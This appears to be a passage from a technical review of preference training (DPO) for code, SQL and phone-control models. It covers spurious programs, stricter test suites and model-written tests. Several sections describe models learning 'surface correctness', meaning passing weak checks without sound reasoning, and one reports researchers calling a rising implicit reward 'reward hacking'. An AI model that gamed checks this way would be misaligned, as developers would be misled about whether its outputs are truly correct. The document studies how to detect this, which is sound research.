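*CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for rejecting correct answers. Its model operates a mobile phone. At each step, the model summarises the screen, plans the next subtask, decides on an action in words and writes the command, such as a click at certain coordinates. A recorded demonstration supplies the correct action.

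They judge each reasoning stage by its information gain, which measures how much the stage helps a separate model predict the correct action:

```
gain of a stage = log[ p(correct action | reasoning up to and including the stage)
                     / p(correct action | reasoning before the stage) ]
```

Suppose the predicted probability of the correct action starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 after the screen summary, drops to 0.25 after the plan and reaches 0.9 after the decision. The gains in log probability are 0.22, −0.69 and 1.28. The negative gain marks the plan as invalid, even though the final action is correct. The total gain of 0.81 depends only on the first and last probabilities, so only the signs of the individual gains reveal a bad step in the middle.

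Liu and colleagues sample ten attempts for each action and form pairs according to how many are right:

- If all ten are right, the chosen attempt has a positive gain at every stage. The rejected one has a non-positive gain at one or more stages and the lowest total.
- If only some are right, the chosen attempt is a right one, preferably with a positive gain at every stage, and the rejected one is a wrong one with a low total.
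- If all ten are wrong, the reference reasoning is the chosen answer, and the attempt with the lowest total is the rejected one.

Correct-answer negatives therefore come only from actions that the model already gets right every time. The table gives the percentage of correct actions on two benchmarks, AITZ and AMEX, before and after Liu and colleagues added these pairs:

| Other pairs in the training set | AITZ | AMEX |
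| --- | --- | --- |
| Right over wrong attempts | 65.93 → 66.98 | 72.15 → 72.61 |
| Right over wrong attempts, and reference over wrong attempts | 64.07 → 65.96 | 71.14 → 70.04 |

Accuracy rose in three of the four comparisons and fell in the other. Adding these pairs also enlarged the training set, and the loss includes an SFT term on every chosen answer, so part of the gain may come from training the model to imitate more answers. Replacing the rejected attempts in the new pairs with correct ones selected at random would show whether the rule for selecting them matters.

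Information gain can also be positive when the reasoning is unsound. In the bathroom example, the reasoning "the toilet is white and the bathtub is grey, so the colours differ" makes the correct answer, "no", much easier to predict. Every stage could have a positive gain, in which case the rule would accept the reasoning as valid. Rejecting it would require comparing the reasoning with the question, which asks about the counter.

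## Signs that a trained model has learned only surface correctness

A model has learned only surface correctness if its programs pass the available check, by running or by printing the expected output, without sound reasoning behind them. DPO can cause this by widening the margin between chosen and rejected programs in ways that don't improve the programs the model writes, or by training the model on chosen programs that passed by luck. Benchmark scores don't measure reasoning because they count only correct outputs.

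### Ten models, with and without written reasoning

*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* reports the largest comparison of what models write before and after DPO. The researchers trained ten open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, to answer the database questions in BIRD. They trained two versions of each model, one whose answers were bare queries averaging 44 tokens and one whose answers were written solutions that worked towards the query, averaging 404 tokens. GPT-4o-mini wrote these solutions for the SFT stage with access to the reference query.

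For DPO, the researchers built pairs from each model's own answers, as Miao and colleagues did, but compared each query's result with the reference query's result. This produced about 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model.

With bare queries, DPO changed the models' accuracy by −1.3 to +0.8 points, and by −0.2 on average, under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Six of the ten models got worse, but most of the changes are too small to distinguish from no change on 1,534 test questions. With written reasoning, all ten models improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points and by 2.6 on average.

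Accuracy lost during SFT doesn't explain these gains, because the two versions had almost the same average accuracy before DPO. It does explain one extreme case, in which the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the solutions. SFT left a 7-billion-parameter model at 40.9%, and DPO raised it to 59.1%, close to the 58.8% it had scored with bare queries and no DPO.

DPO on bare queries raised the accuracy of all ten models by about one point on average when they sampled their answers at random instead of greedily. So it moved some probability from wrong queries to right ones, but seldom enough to correct a model's greedy answer.

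### Queries that no longer ran

The researchers looked more closely at the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Correct (%) | Did not run (%) | Average query length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare queries, SFT | 58.8 | 2.0 | 173 |
| Bare queries, SFT and DPO | 59.0 | 19.6 | 219 |
| With reasoning, SFT | 57.4 | 7.6 | 178 |
| With reasoning, SFT and DPO | 61.9 | 5.1 | 182 |

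After DPO on bare queries, nearly a fifth of the model's queries didn't run. When asked how many superheroes of the race "god/eternal" are male, the model began a normal query and then wrote both conditions in Chinese, although the training answers contained no Chinese. The conditions had the right meaning, but no database could run them. Another query repeated the word "alignment" over and over, and others had missing spaces or misplaced keywords.

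Pairs labelled by running queries could still make a model worse at writing queries that run, because the label depends on whether the result matches, and most failed queries run without error. Before DPO, about 41% of the bare queries were wrong and only 2% didn't run. If the training questions were similar, only about one rejected query in twenty crashed. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower share, with execution errors in only 3% of incorrect queries in a pilot experiment.

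Nearly all the pairs therefore contrast two queries that run, so they don't directly train the model to keep its SQL valid. According to the gradient analysis, some displaced probability might then shift to broken code and cause a slight drop, but the drop here was much larger.

The table also reports that 59.0% of the queries were correct and 19.6% didn't run. If both figures come from the same checkpoint, 73% of the queries that ran were correct, up from 60% before DPO. That would be a large improvement in reasoning from training that barely changed the overall score. The figures may come from different checkpoints, because accuracy peaked during DPO and then fell. Or DPO may have mostly broken queries that were wrong anyway, which would raise the share of running queries that were correct even if reasoning didn't improve.

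### Why the implicit reward kept rising

During DPO on bare queries, the average implicit reward of the model's own samples kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The researchers call this reward hacking and conclude that the reward model implicit in DPO mistakes worsening outputs for improving ones. There is a simpler explanation, which follows from the definition of the implicit reward:

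```
average of β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over the model's own samples
    = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. The average implicit reward of a model's own samples is β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model, so it starts at 0 and becomes positive whichever way the model moves, even towards gibberish. Suppose the reference model gives a garbled query a probability of e⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it e⁻²⁰. With β = 0.1, the query has an implicit reward of +4 only because the model has become more likely to write it.

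The rising reward shows that the model kept moving away from the reference model after doing so had stopped helping. With written reasoning, the reward levelled off at about the same time as accuracy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in a summarisation task. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, used seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality first rose with distance from the reference and then fell. This curve fitted the results well:

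```
quality = d · (a − b · log d),    d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Models that were free to move far from the reference often peaked in quality only a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy (how often it ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one) had no clear relation to summary quality. A code pipeline that picks its checkpoint by margin or ranking accuracy could therefore pick a bad one.

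Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 didn't improve the bare-query model's accuracy, although a larger β should limit the drift by keeping the model closer to the reference. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 57.8%, a difference of about 18 questions that may be noise. Adding the SFT loss on the chosen queries raised accuracy slightly, to 60.0%.

### Which errors DPO repaired

The researchers also sorted the errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by type and counted how many DPO corrected. The two columns describe different models, so each has its own set of initial errors:

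| Error before DPO | Corrected, bare queries | Corrected, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tables joined on the wrong key | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 18 of 56 (32.1%) |
| Duplicates or missing values ignored | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 12 of 30 (40.0%) |
| Invented table or column | 14 of 59 (23.7%) | 28 of 102 (27.5%) |
| Syntax error | 2 of 14 (14.3%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| All 17 types | 86 of 643 (13.4%) | 145 of 634 (22.9%) |

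The difference across all error types is well beyond chance, but most individual types have too few cases to interpret. For example, one more corrected syntax error would change the rate for that type by about seven points.

Joins show how reasoning can help. One question asks for the district of a certain loan. The database links loans to accounts and accounts to districts, but the model matched the loan's account number directly with a district number. Both are whole numbers, so the query runs and returns a meaningless result. A model that first writes out how the tables connect might notice that it needs the accounts table. Pairs that include this reasoning also let DPO directly train the model's decision about how to join the tables.

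The reasoning model's queries failed to run more often than the small number of syntax errors suggests. Syntax errors and invented tables or columns together account for 117 of the 1,534 queries, which matches the 7.6% that didn't run before DPO. After DPO, about 78 queries didn't run, a drop of 39. DPO corrected 30 of the original 117 but introduced 21 errors of these two types in queries that had been correct, for a net gain of nine correct answers. If all these figures describe the same outputs, the other 30 or so queries of that drop started to run but returned wrong results, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement in executability was only surface correctness.

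DPO corrected 70 more queries than it broke, and 61 of those had previously run but returned wrong results. This is good evidence that DPO improved the decisions behind the queries, but weaker evidence that it improved the written reasoning, because the researchers checked only the queries' results. GPT-4o-mini was also given the reference query when it wrote its solutions and told not to mention it, so a model could have learned from them to write explanations that fit a query without leading to it.

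### Spurious programs before DPO

A model can also learn surface correctness from the chosen program, which may have passed by luck. Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into executable programs, knew about this problem well before DPO. They often trained on sentences paired with correct outputs rather than correct programs, because only experts could write the programs. They called a program spurious if it returned the right output but had the wrong meaning, as the toilet program does.

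In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) worked on a task much like the bathroom question. A program checks a statement such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" against an image and returns true or false. Each statement came with four images, and they accepted a program only if it was right about all four. This cut a random program's chance of passing from 1/2 to 1/16. In the earlier yes/no example, a quarter of the passing programs were unsound, and testing each program in four rooms would reduce that share to 4%.

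But wrong programs do not answer at random. A program that omits the check for "small" gives the wrong answer only when an image has yellow items away from the walls and none of them is small, and the four images may not include that case. The four-image rule was not enough on its own, so Goldman and colleagues also replaced specific words with categories. "Exactly 3 yellow squares" and "at least 2 blue circles" then followed the same pattern, and the method favoured program patterns that succeeded across many statements. Their parser reached 82.5% accuracy, 14.7 points above the previous best.

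Later work also compared programs with each other. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) favours programs that translate the same phrase in the same way across related statements. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) compares programs by their execution results and uses a majority vote to remove those that behave very differently from the rest.

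A DPO pipeline could apply the same idea to its passing programs. If most of them look up the counter, the toilet program will eventually give a different answer from theirs in another room, and the pipeline could then use it as a rejected sample. This would fail if most of the passing programs shared the same mistake.

### Matching results on a single database

Text-to-SQL pipelines usually accept a query if it returns the same result as the reference query on one database. If the reference query selects people aged 34 or older, a query for people older than 34 also passes unless the database contains someone who is exactly 34.

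Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed a stricter measure, called test-suite accuracy. They build the databases for each reference query in three steps:

1. They make small changes to the query, such as a different comparison, number or column. This gives an average of 94 "neighbour" queries, most of which mean something else.
2. They generate 1,000 random databases with the right structure and add values from the query along with close variants, such as 34 and 35.
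3. They go through the databases and keep one only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that the databases kept so far do not separate.

The test suite has an average of 42 databases per query, and a predicted query must match the reference on all of them. The researchers tested 21 systems on the Spider benchmark. On average, 6.5% of predictions matched on the original database but failed on the test suite, and the figure was 11.0% for the hardest questions.

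*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* also reports results for three models trained on Spider. The training pairs were labelled using one database per question because no test suites existed for those questions. With written reasoning, DPO raised average accuracy by 2.3 points on the original databases but only 1.5 points on the test suites. So about a third of the gain came from queries that matched only on the original database, which is consistent with the models having learned partly from queries that passed by luck. The evidence is weak, because one point is only about ten questions and the models trained without written reasoning didn't show the same pattern.

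Better labels might not take much computing time. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the full test suite with one randomly generated database, they got the same verdicts on all 21 systems. They still recommend the full suite for evaluation, but suggest the faster check may be good enough for training.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to search for a small database on which a predicted query and the reference query give different results. Under this check, the accuracy of ten strong systems on BIRD fell by 10 to 14 points. Wrong queries that had passed by luck seem to explain only part of this drop. In a random sample of 50 disagreements from one system, the prediction was at fault in only 26%. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the reference query was wrong in most of the rest.

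One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. Results marked "-" or "+-" are normal, and the predicted query correctly excludes both. The reference uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The part after `OR` is a string, not a comparison, so the database treats it as false and the reference wrongly includes patients marked "+-". On BIRD's own database, both queries happen to return the same date.

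In this case, the weak check gives the right label by accident. A stricter check would detect that the sound query differs from the reference and reject it. Adding test databases therefore improves the preference pairs only if the reference query is right, so a pipeline should check its references before making its tests stricter.

### Tests written by the model itself

Many coding problems have no reference tests, so some pipelines ask the model to write them. In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a dataset that Starcoder2-15B had written and filtered with its own tests. When they assessed it with the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2, only 48% of the answers were correct.

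Their remedy is to have the model write several programs and several tests, run every program on every test, and use the results to decide which of each to trust. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the model writes three programs and three tests, one of them wrong (an invented example):

| Program | [3, 1, 2] → 3 | [−2, −5] → −2 | [4, 7] → 4 (wrong test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
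| `max(xs)` | pass | pass | fail |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | pass | fail | fail |
| `min(xs)` | fail | fail | pass |

For the chosen side, the method, DSTC, takes the program that passes the most tests, `max(xs)`, and the hardest test it passes, the one with negative numbers. For the rejected side, it takes the easiest test that at least one program fails, [3, 1, 2], and the weakest program that fails it, `min(xs)`. The wrong test has no effect here, but it would if most programs contained the same mistake.

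DSTC then appends the selected test to each program and trains on the combined text. The chosen program passes its test and the rejected program fails its test, so the label is accurate for the combined text even if both programs are wrong.

Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the pairs with tests written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Their percentages imply this breakdown:

| Programs in the pair | Ordinary selection (%) | DSTC (%) |
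| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the chosen program correct | 26.2 | 36.9 |
| Both correct | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Both wrong | 50.7 | 46.4 |
| Only the rejected program correct | 4.2 | 1.7 |

DSTC produces more pairs in the right order and fewer in reverse order than ordinary selection, but nearly half of its chosen programs are still wrong. DPO on these pairs raised Starcoder2's score on HumanEval from 72.0 to 74.4, while ordinary selection lowered it to 70.1. On HumanEval Plus, which uses many more tests per problem, DSTC raised the score from 62.2 to 66.5 and ordinary selection left it unchanged. The gain on the stricter version suggests that the model learned more than how to pass easy tests, although it is only seven problems. On MBPP, ordinary selection did slightly better than DSTC.

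Both parts of the method seem to matter. The HumanEval Plus score was 65.2 without the appended tests. With the tests but without the careful selection, it was 62.2, no better than before training.

### Which tasks make lucky success likely

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that models rarely reach right answers by luck, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with reference solutions. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested.

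The result was very different when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why. The explanation was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers.

Suppose a model reasons soundly with probability s and otherwise guesses among k equally likely answers. The share of its correct answers that are lucky is then:

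```
lucky share = [(1 − s) / k] / [s + (1 − s) / k]
```

| Possible answers | Lucky share if s = 60% | Lucky share if s = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (yes or no) | 25% | 82% |
| 4 (multiple choice) | 14% | 69% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.07% | 0.9% |

The last column shows that the model's ability matters as well as the number of possible answers. On hard yes/no questions, most of a weak model's programs that return the right answer could be spurious. A pipeline also has the fewest sound programs to choose from on these questions.

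However, guessing can't explain all the unsound reasoning. Ding and colleagues found it even in correct solutions to AIME problems, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work often. Models with tool-induced myopia search for the answer with a program instead of guessing, so a large set of possible answers doesn't prevent them from leaving out the argument.

The rates for the pairwise task may also be too high. An explanation counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human's, so some of the 26% to 44% may be valid criticisms that the human didn't mention.

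A wrong program is especially likely to match the expected output by luck when that output is a small count or empty. One reference query in Spider selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, in that order, so it always returns an empty result, and any other query that returns nothing will match it.

### Measurements that would expose the problem

The first measurement to report is executability, which DeepThink3D's evaluation lacks. It should be measured on the model's first attempt, before any repair, and on the same checkpoint as the accuracy score.

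Accuracy among the programs that run is a natural second measure, but it can rise just because more of the hard questions end in crashes. Tracking each question avoids this problem. A table comparing each question's outcome (crash, wrong output or correct output) before and after DPO would show how many crashes became correct programs, how many became programs that run but give wrong output, and how many correct programs DPO broke.

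Held-out tests can show whether a model has learned to exploit weaknesses in the check that labelled its pairs. Developers can score the model before and after DPO, both on the kind of tests used to build the pairs and on stricter tests not used in training. If accuracy rises much more on the first kind, part of the gain is surface correctness. The Spider results with written reasoning show a mild version of this pattern.

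Altered inputs test whether a program depends on the right facts. If someone repaints the white toilet grey, the correct bathroom program still prints "no", but the toilet program now finds two grey objects and prints "yes". A systematic way to find such changes, based on the neighbour queries of Zhong and colleagues, is to alter one word of the correct program at a time and look for rooms in which the output changes. The altered inputs should remain realistic. Zhong and colleagues warn that a random basketball database might list a team as the loser although it scored more points, and a sensible query could then fail.

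None of these tests can detect a faulty explanation attached to a correct program. That requires checking the explanation's steps, which automatic judges do much better with a good reference. On 49 hand-labelled explanations from the pairwise task, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 73% when it judged them directly and 92% when it compared their main points with a human's. The cheaper GPT-5 mini was correct on 49% and 86%, respectively. The judge should also be a different model from any that helped select the training pairs.
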